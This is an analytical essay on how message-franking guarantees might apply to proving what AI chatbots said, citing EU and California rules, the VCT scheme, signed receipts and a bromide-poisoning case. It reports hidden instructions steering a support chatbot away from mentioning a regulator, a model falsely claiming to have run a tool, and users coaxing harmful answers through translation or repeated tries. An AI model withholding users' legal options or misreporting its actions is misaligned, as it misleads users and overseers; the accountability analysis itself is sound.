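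The European Commission has also placed ChatGPT under the DSA's stricter rules for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. DW reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to face them, and that OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks related to illegal content, the protection of minors and users' mental health. User reports would be an obvious source of information about these risks, but the duty concerns the whole service and doesn't define what an individual user has to prove.

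The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A user's complaint might alert a developer to an incident, but this duty gives the user no right to have the chatbot's answer authenticated.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works in a similar way for the most serious dangers. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office must also create a channel for the public to report them. A report has to include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, but it doesn't require proof of what a model wrote. Few users would have anything to report, because the definition covers events such as a catastrophe or an injury caused by loss of control over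 a model, and would not include the poisoning of one man by bad dietary advice.

SB 243, another California law from 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law doesn't create a process for complaints about a particular answer. People injured by a violation can sue, but they would have to prove what the chatbot wrote with the same kinds of evidence as in any other lawsuit.

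Campaigners want to go further. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law that, if a legislature adopted it, would give users the right to download any of their conversations that the company has retained, in a format that both people and computers can read. The man could have taken his copy straight to the hospital. However, the bill's provision on downloads doesn't require the company to sign the file, so he could have edited it first. He also couldn't have downloaded the conversation if the company hadn't retained it.

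The draft would also make a company liable for injuries its chatbot caused even if it had taken all reasonable care. OpenAI's reply to the bromism case, that its terms exclude medical use, might then be a much weaker defense. This liability would give companies more reason to dispute that their chatbots gave the harmful answers, and could also encourage dishonest claimants to invent them.

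## Which guarantees of franking carry over to chatbots

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a scheme that applies message franking to a chatbot's answers. The closest proposal is *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which the user and the server jointly sign a record of the user's conversations. This is meant to provide *non-repudiation*, which means that neither side can later disown the record. Facebook, by contrast, designed franking so that outsiders couldn't verify a report. To judge whether franking would suit chatbots, we therefore have to compare its published guarantees with the published facts about chatbot services.

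### When the judge is also the accused

On Messenger, the three parties have separate interests. Ana may be abusive, Ben may be lying about her, and Facebook carries the message, stamps it and judges the report. Facebook uses reports to identify users who break its terms of service. If Ben's report succeeds, Ana may lose her account, but Facebook loses very little.

With ChatGPT, OpenAI makes the model that writes the answer, runs the service that delivers it and judges the complaint.

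| | Messenger | ChatGPT | An operator's chatbot on OpenAI's model | Meta's Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the reported text | Ana | OpenAI's model | OpenAI's model, following the operator's instructions | Meta AI, inside a TEE |
| Delivers it | Facebook | OpenAI | OpenAI, then the operator | Meta |
| Reports it | Ben | The user | The operator's customer | The user |
| Judges the report | Facebook | OpenAI | The operator, OpenAI or both | Meta |
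| May lose if the report succeeds | Ana | OpenAI | The operator and OpenAI | Meta |

Users can easily overlook this. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) points out that people often treat AI assistants as personal tools, although companies own the assistants and control access to the data.

The security definitions for franking depend on the separation of roles. Namavari and Ristenpart allow for a malicious platform when they define the confidentiality of unreported messages, but when they define the security of reporting, they trust the platform and distrust only the users' apps. Their proof that users can report every message the users' apps accept therefore assumes that the platform follows the protocol.

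The proof is still correct for chatbots, but it doesn't cover the situation that matters, where the platform itself might want the man's report about bromide to fail. The platform could give him a worthless stamp or declare a valid one invalid. He couldn't show that it had done either, because checking the stamp, which is a MAC, requires the platform's secret key.

The definition of transcript integrity fits chatbots much better because it concerns whether users can fool an honest platform with a false report. A developer has no reason to deceive itself about whether a complaint is forged.

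When another company operates the chatbot, some of the separation between the judge and the accused returns. If a bank's chatbot runs on OpenAI's model and gives ruinous advice, OpenAI can judge the complaint as a separate company from the bank. But OpenAI's model wrote the advice, so OpenAI still has something to lose. Research by Gregoire and colleagues on outside moderators separates the platform from the judge, but the accused in their setting is still another user.

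### Confidentiality of unreported conversations

The privacy of a franked conversation comes from its encryption. Franking lets people report messages without giving up that privacy. Facebook intended Secret Conversations to stay private even if its own servers were compromised, as long as the apps on users' devices worked as designed.

ChatGPT conversations aren't private from OpenAI, whose server decrypts every prompt and produces every answer. Facebook can't see the message it has to stamp, so it needs two tags: Ana's app commits to the text, and Facebook stamps the commitment. A company that can see the text can compute a MAC or a signature directly from it. Hiding the text in a commitment first would help only against outsiders who saw the tags and tried to guess a short text, a risk Guan addresses by adding a random number to requests.

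On Private Processing, Meta's ordinary servers carry only ciphertext, as they do on Messenger. But privacy then depends on TEEs, which Knodel and Fábrega consider a substantial improvement on processing readable text but not equal to end-to-end encryption. Knodel and Fábrega would allow a provider to process encrypted messages off the user's device, provided that no third party can see or use the content without breaking the encryption and that the provider uses it only to fulfil that user's requests. A physical attack on the hardware would violate the first condition, since the attacker could read the text without breaking any encryption.

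Users also rely on the public log of approved software. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that this log has faced scrutiny. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that Cloudflare's log is simple and has no *Merkle tree*. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all entries, pair by pair, into a single value, so anyone who has saved that value can detect a change to an old entry. Without one, users must trust Cloudflare more. Franking would neither fix nor worsen these weaknesses.

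### Receiver binding

On Messenger, receiver binding protects Ana from a report of something she never sent. With a chatbot, it would protect the developer from reports of answers the chatbot never gave. This guarantee carries over best because the developer holds the key and benefits from an accurate check. It doesn't require franking, since signed responses and receipts from sealed hardware already provide it.

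A verified report would prove less about a chatbot than it does about a sender on Messenger. The recipient of a Messenger message can't make the sender's phone write a threat, but chatbot users have a great deal of influence over what the model writes. Someone could ask for an English translation of a Spanish sentence that recommends sodium bromide as table salt, then report the English sentence as dietary advice. The report would pass every cryptographic check, because the model did write those words. The developer would need the prompt to see that the sentence was a translation.

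A user can also ask repeatedly until the model makes a mistake. If a model recommended bromide in 1% of attempts (a made-up rate), someone who tried 200 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one such answer. The report would be genuine and would help the developer find the fault. But a reviewer who saw only that answer could badly overestimate the danger to someone who asked once.

### Sender binding

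Sender binding should ensure that a user can report any answer he can read. When Ana messages Ben on Messenger, Ben's app enforces this by discarding any message whose franking tag doesn't match. Facebook wrote the app but had no reason to help Ana escape a report. OpenAI writes the ChatGPT app, so the company being reported would also control the software that checks the user's evidence.

Timing is also a problem. Ben's app has the whole message before it displays anything, but most chatbots show an answer while the model is still producing it, and nobody can compute a tag over the complete text until it is finished. By the time the app found that the tag was wrong, the man might have read the advice. The service could delay the answer until it was complete, but users would lose the gradual display. Signing checkpoints along the way, as AEX does, keeps that display but lets a dishonest user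 cut off a later warning.

Even when the franking tag is correct, the app can't check the reporting tag. This matters little on Messenger because Facebook has nothing to gain from issuing a bad reporting tag. The draft IETF protocol adds a signature to the reporting tag, but the signature only reveals tampering by other companies along the way. It would still be valid if the company that signs the tag had deliberately made it incorrectly.

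A company that offers no way to verify a report doesn't need any of these tricks. A BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline reports a cybersecurity expert's warning that WhatsApp might escape accountability when Incognito Chat goes wrong, because it would have no access to the chat history. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* identifies the expert as Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey. He thinks people's questions to an AI should remain private, but warns that users have to rely heavily on the AI not to mislead them. Meta says its guardrails will block harmful or illegal requests. A question about replacing table salt is neither, so such guardrails might not stop the bromide answer.

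### Third-party deniability

On Messenger, deniability mainly protects Ana if someone steals Ben's messages. With a chatbot, the other party is a company, which has a much weaker claim to keep its answers deniable. The user now has the private matters to protect, and may also need to convince an outsider of what the chatbot said.

Court cases described by Xing and colleagues show the value of both verifiability and deniability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted complete conversation records to argue that chatbots' answers had contributed to harm. They would have benefited from evidence that anyone could verify. In the criminal case *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent, so deniability would have helped the defendant. Xing and colleagues note that in all these cases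 the authenticity of the records depended on methods such as seizing devices, trusting the platform's logs or obtaining admissions, rather than on cryptography.

A franking stamp would have some value in court, because a judge could order the developer to check it and lying about the result would be risky. But in a dispute over the bromide answer, the developer would be the defendant, whereas the company checking the stamp on a message from Ana would have little stake in the case.

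Signing the answers but leaving the prompts deniable would protect users only partly, because an answer that begins "Since you take lithium for bipolar disorder" reveals the diagnosis even without the question.

### The bromide answer in three situations

Suppose first that the service keeps the conversation. When the man presses the thumbs-down button, OpenAI compares his complaint with the exchange in his account and can establish what the model wrote, when, and what he had asked. A forged answer would not be in the log. A stamp would add almost nothing for OpenAI, because the log contains the same text and its context. It would be useful if he had deleted the chat or if OpenAI's log had expired. It would not help his doctors, who couldn't check it themselves, but a signature or a web proof could convince them.

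Now suppose he used an operator's chatbot under zero data retention. OpenAI's server read the answer but kept no copy, and Private Safety Processing wouldn't provide one. In CBINEWS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia describes it as a way to detect abuse without sacrificing privacy, not as a forensic record, and notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI can use its safety signals to decide whether enforcement is necessary. These signals help OpenAI act against a customer who misuses the model, but they don't let it check what the model told that customer's users.

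The man could prove his case if he had saved a signed receipt when he received the answer. The receipt would show that the service sent this text in response to this request, and OpenAI could verify it without a log. A commitment that hid the text would again add nothing, because the service had already read it. Without a receipt, he would depend on the operator to produce its records, which might be against its interests.

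Finally, suppose he asked Incognito Chat. This case is the closest to Messenger, because the company carries text it can't read. Meta says that it doesn't save these conversations and that messages disappear by default, so after three months he would probably have nothing to report. A transparency report exported in time could show that his phone had connected to a genuine TEE running approved software, but not what answer the TEE had sent.

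In Incognito Chat, a commitment could at least hide the text from the servers that carry it, but it might not be necessary. The program inside the TEE has the text, so it can authenticate the answer directly, as Phala's receipts do. An investigating agent like the one Shiina and colleagues demonstrated would be no use because it needs a saved conversation, and Incognito Chat doesn't save conversations.

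More people may soon be in this position. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that on 25 November OpenAI began a pilot with a few business customers in which its models process data inside sealed hardware that the company can't look into. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges for such systems and calls the subject an open area of exploration.

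### What a chatbot's answer depends on

Ana's message is finished when she sends it, and Ben sees all of it. A chatbot computes its answer from many inputs, some of which the user doesn't see. A proof that covers only the visible text may therefore leave out the cause of a harmful answer.

The user's own prompt is fairly easy to include in a report. Transcript franking needs acknowledgements to prove what Alice wrote, because the platform can't tell whether Bob's app was able to read it. A chatbot service, however, must have received some prompt to respond, and a receipt can include a hash of the request. Earlier turns are harder to include. On services that keep no history, a signed hash of the request shows which earlier turns the service received but not whether the model wrote the answers in them, so the person reporting would need a separate receipt for each earlier answer.

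#### Hidden instructions and memory

*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, October 2026) described instructions in WhatsApp's help pages that were invisible on the screen. WhatsApp's European privacy policy tells users they can complain to a data protection regulator and names the law that gives them this right. The notes told an AI not to recommend the regulator, and not to cite the law once a user had mentioned a lawyer. Saltman's team then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre. WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed.

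A customer who reported an answer from that chatbot could have proved what the answer said, but not why it left out the regulator. To include the instruction in the report, the customer would have had to know it existed.

Meta has a partial remedy in Private Processing. Meta keeps the system prompts private but records a hash of each one in Cloudflare's log, and the TEE's attestation covers them. If Meta later gave an auditor a prompt, the auditor could confirm that it matched the logged hash, but the user would still depend on Meta to provide it. An operator normally writes the system prompt for its own chatbot, so a developer that keeps no logs would have to ask the operator for it.

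Some chatbots also store facts from earlier conversations and add them to the prompt. If a chatbot had stored the fact that the man ran a cleaning business, his question might have seemed to be about cleaning products, and telling him that bromide can replace chloride might have been a reasonable answer. The same answer would look reckless to a reviewer who saw only a question about salt. The stored facts may also have changed by the time he complains, so the developer would need a record of what they were when the model answered.

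#### Tool results

A chatbot that searches the web may give a bad answer because of a bad page. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes NABAOS, a system that records what each tool returned. When the model requests a tool, separate software runs it and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and SHA-256 hashes of the input and the raw output. The software also computes an HMAC over these details with a key that the model can't access. If the model claims to have run a search that has no receipt, the software can detect that the claim was invented.

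This is the same kind of MAC that Facebook uses for its stamps, but it protects against a different party. The operator's software holds the key, so the operator could still forge a receipt. The receipt also contains only a hash of the raw output, so if the page changed after the search, an investigator could tell that the current version was different but couldn't recover the old one. Investigating a complaint about bromide would require a saved copy of the page itself.

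#### Edited and regenerated answers

Transcript franking assumes that people add messages to a conversation and that each person's messages have a fixed order. Chatbot users can split a conversation into branches by changing an earlier question or asking for another answer to the same question.

Xing and colleagues designed VCT for this. It treats each question and its answer as one unit and hashes that unit together with the previous unit's hash. Suppose the man asks about salt, receives the bromide answer and presses "regenerate", which produces advice to see a dietitian. VCT keeps the bromide answer and adds the new one as a second branch from the same earlier point. A Merkle tree combines the ends of all the branches into one hash for the conversation, and another combines all of a user's conversations into one hash for the account. The user and the server both sign the account's hash.

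If the server later removed the bromide answer or reordered the turns, the hashes would no longer match. Deleting a conversation replaces its hash with a deletion record that still commits to the earlier state. The user's devices also exchange the signed hashes, so they can detect a server that shows them different histories.

To share part of a conversation, VCT copies the selected exchanges into a separate chain of hashes, and both the user and the server sign the end of the chain. A hospital could then verify the extract without relying on OpenAI's website. But OpenAI would have to sign the extract when the man wanted to share it, and might refuse. He could still use the account's hash, which OpenAI had signed earlier, to prove that the exchange was in his history.

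Xing and colleagues report that the main operations take at most a few milliseconds in a prototype. For 21 KB of text, the security data takes up about 190 bytes, or 0.9% of the storage. VCT addresses a problem that franking research hasn't and requires little computation or storage, but it gives up deniability to do so.

#### Model versions and anonymous users

The man's doctors could only guess which version of ChatGPT he had used. Franking doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't matter to Ben which version of the app Ana was running. A chatbot's developer needs to know the version to work out where to look for the fault and whether a newer model has already fixed it. Meta logs a hash of every model it uses in Private Processing, and its transparency reports cover all the TEEs that handled a request. A report should therefore make it possible to identify the model, even though Meta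 keeps the model private.

Franking also conflicts with anonymity. Facebook's stamp includes the names of the sender and the recipient. With a chatbot, the sender is always the service, so the only question is whether to include the recipient's name. Private Processing uses anonymous credentials so that Meta can't tell who is asking. A stamp that included the user's name would remove that anonymity, but if the stamp left the name out, anyone who obtained the text and its proof could file the report.

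How much this matters depends on the purpose of the report. A developer that wants to correct dangerous advice needs to know what the model wrote, not who read it. If the man wants compensation, he has to show through other evidence that he received the advice.

### The case for franking as a template

A good argument for franking is that the company doesn't have to keep a record of conversations to handle complaints, because the user's device keeps the evidence. The company stores its keys and learns about a conversation only when the user chooses to report it, so unreported questions about illness or debt stay out of its logs. Monitoring does require a record, since, as Gogia observes in CBINEWS, a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information over time.

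Message franking is also fast and has long been used on Messenger. Its definitions can help in assessing a service even if its tags aren't useful there. For example, checking for sender binding exposes a gap in WhatsApp's transparency reports, which contain the chatbot's answer but no described way to authenticate it. These definitions will be needed more if more companies run services whose content they can't read.

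One objection is that franking works on Messenger largely because Facebook is a fairly neutral judge. A stamp that only the chatbot's developer can check protects the developer from forged reports but not the user from the developer. Storing the evidence on the user's device creates another weakness, because the device has to keep it. Messenger keeps disappearing messages only briefly after hiding them, which is long enough to report a threat the user has just read. The man discovered the harm after three months, so the evidence would have been available only if his phone had kept a conversation that he might have chosen to make temporary.

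### The case for look-up or signed answers

The opposing argument is that simpler methods already cover nearly everyone. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally keep consumers' conversations for some time, so the developer can look up a reported answer and see the prompts that led to it. A tag can match that context only if the user saves the whole conversation.

If the company keeps no log, it can sign its answers instead. The user's software can check a signature as soon as the answer is complete, so the user finds out immediately if the evidence is defective. The developer can't later claim that the check failed, because a court or a hospital can repeat it. Signing inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) extends this to services where the company can't read the conversations. On this view, chatbots don't have the problem that franking solves, which is how to stamp a message that only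 the two users have seen.

This is persuasive about authenticity, but both methods have drawbacks for the user. Look-up requires the company to hold everyone's conversations, and it fails once the company has deleted them. It also proves authenticity only to the company, because the company controls the log. Signatures are risky because anyone who obtains them can use them to prove what was said. An abusive partner who copied the man's phone could prove to his employer what he had asked about his health, and the police could do the same in a prosecution. A person who uses Incognito Chat for the privacy of its disappearing messages may not want a permanent, verifiable record of each one.

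Asymmetric franking offers something in between, convincing one chosen moderator while leaving the message deniable to everyone else. If that moderator were independent of the developer, the user would have a more neutral judge without giving a thief the same proof. But the published schemes were designed for messages between people, where the moderator can act against an abusive user, for instance by revoking a credential. An outside moderator that verified the bromide answer would have no comparable power to make a developer change its model.
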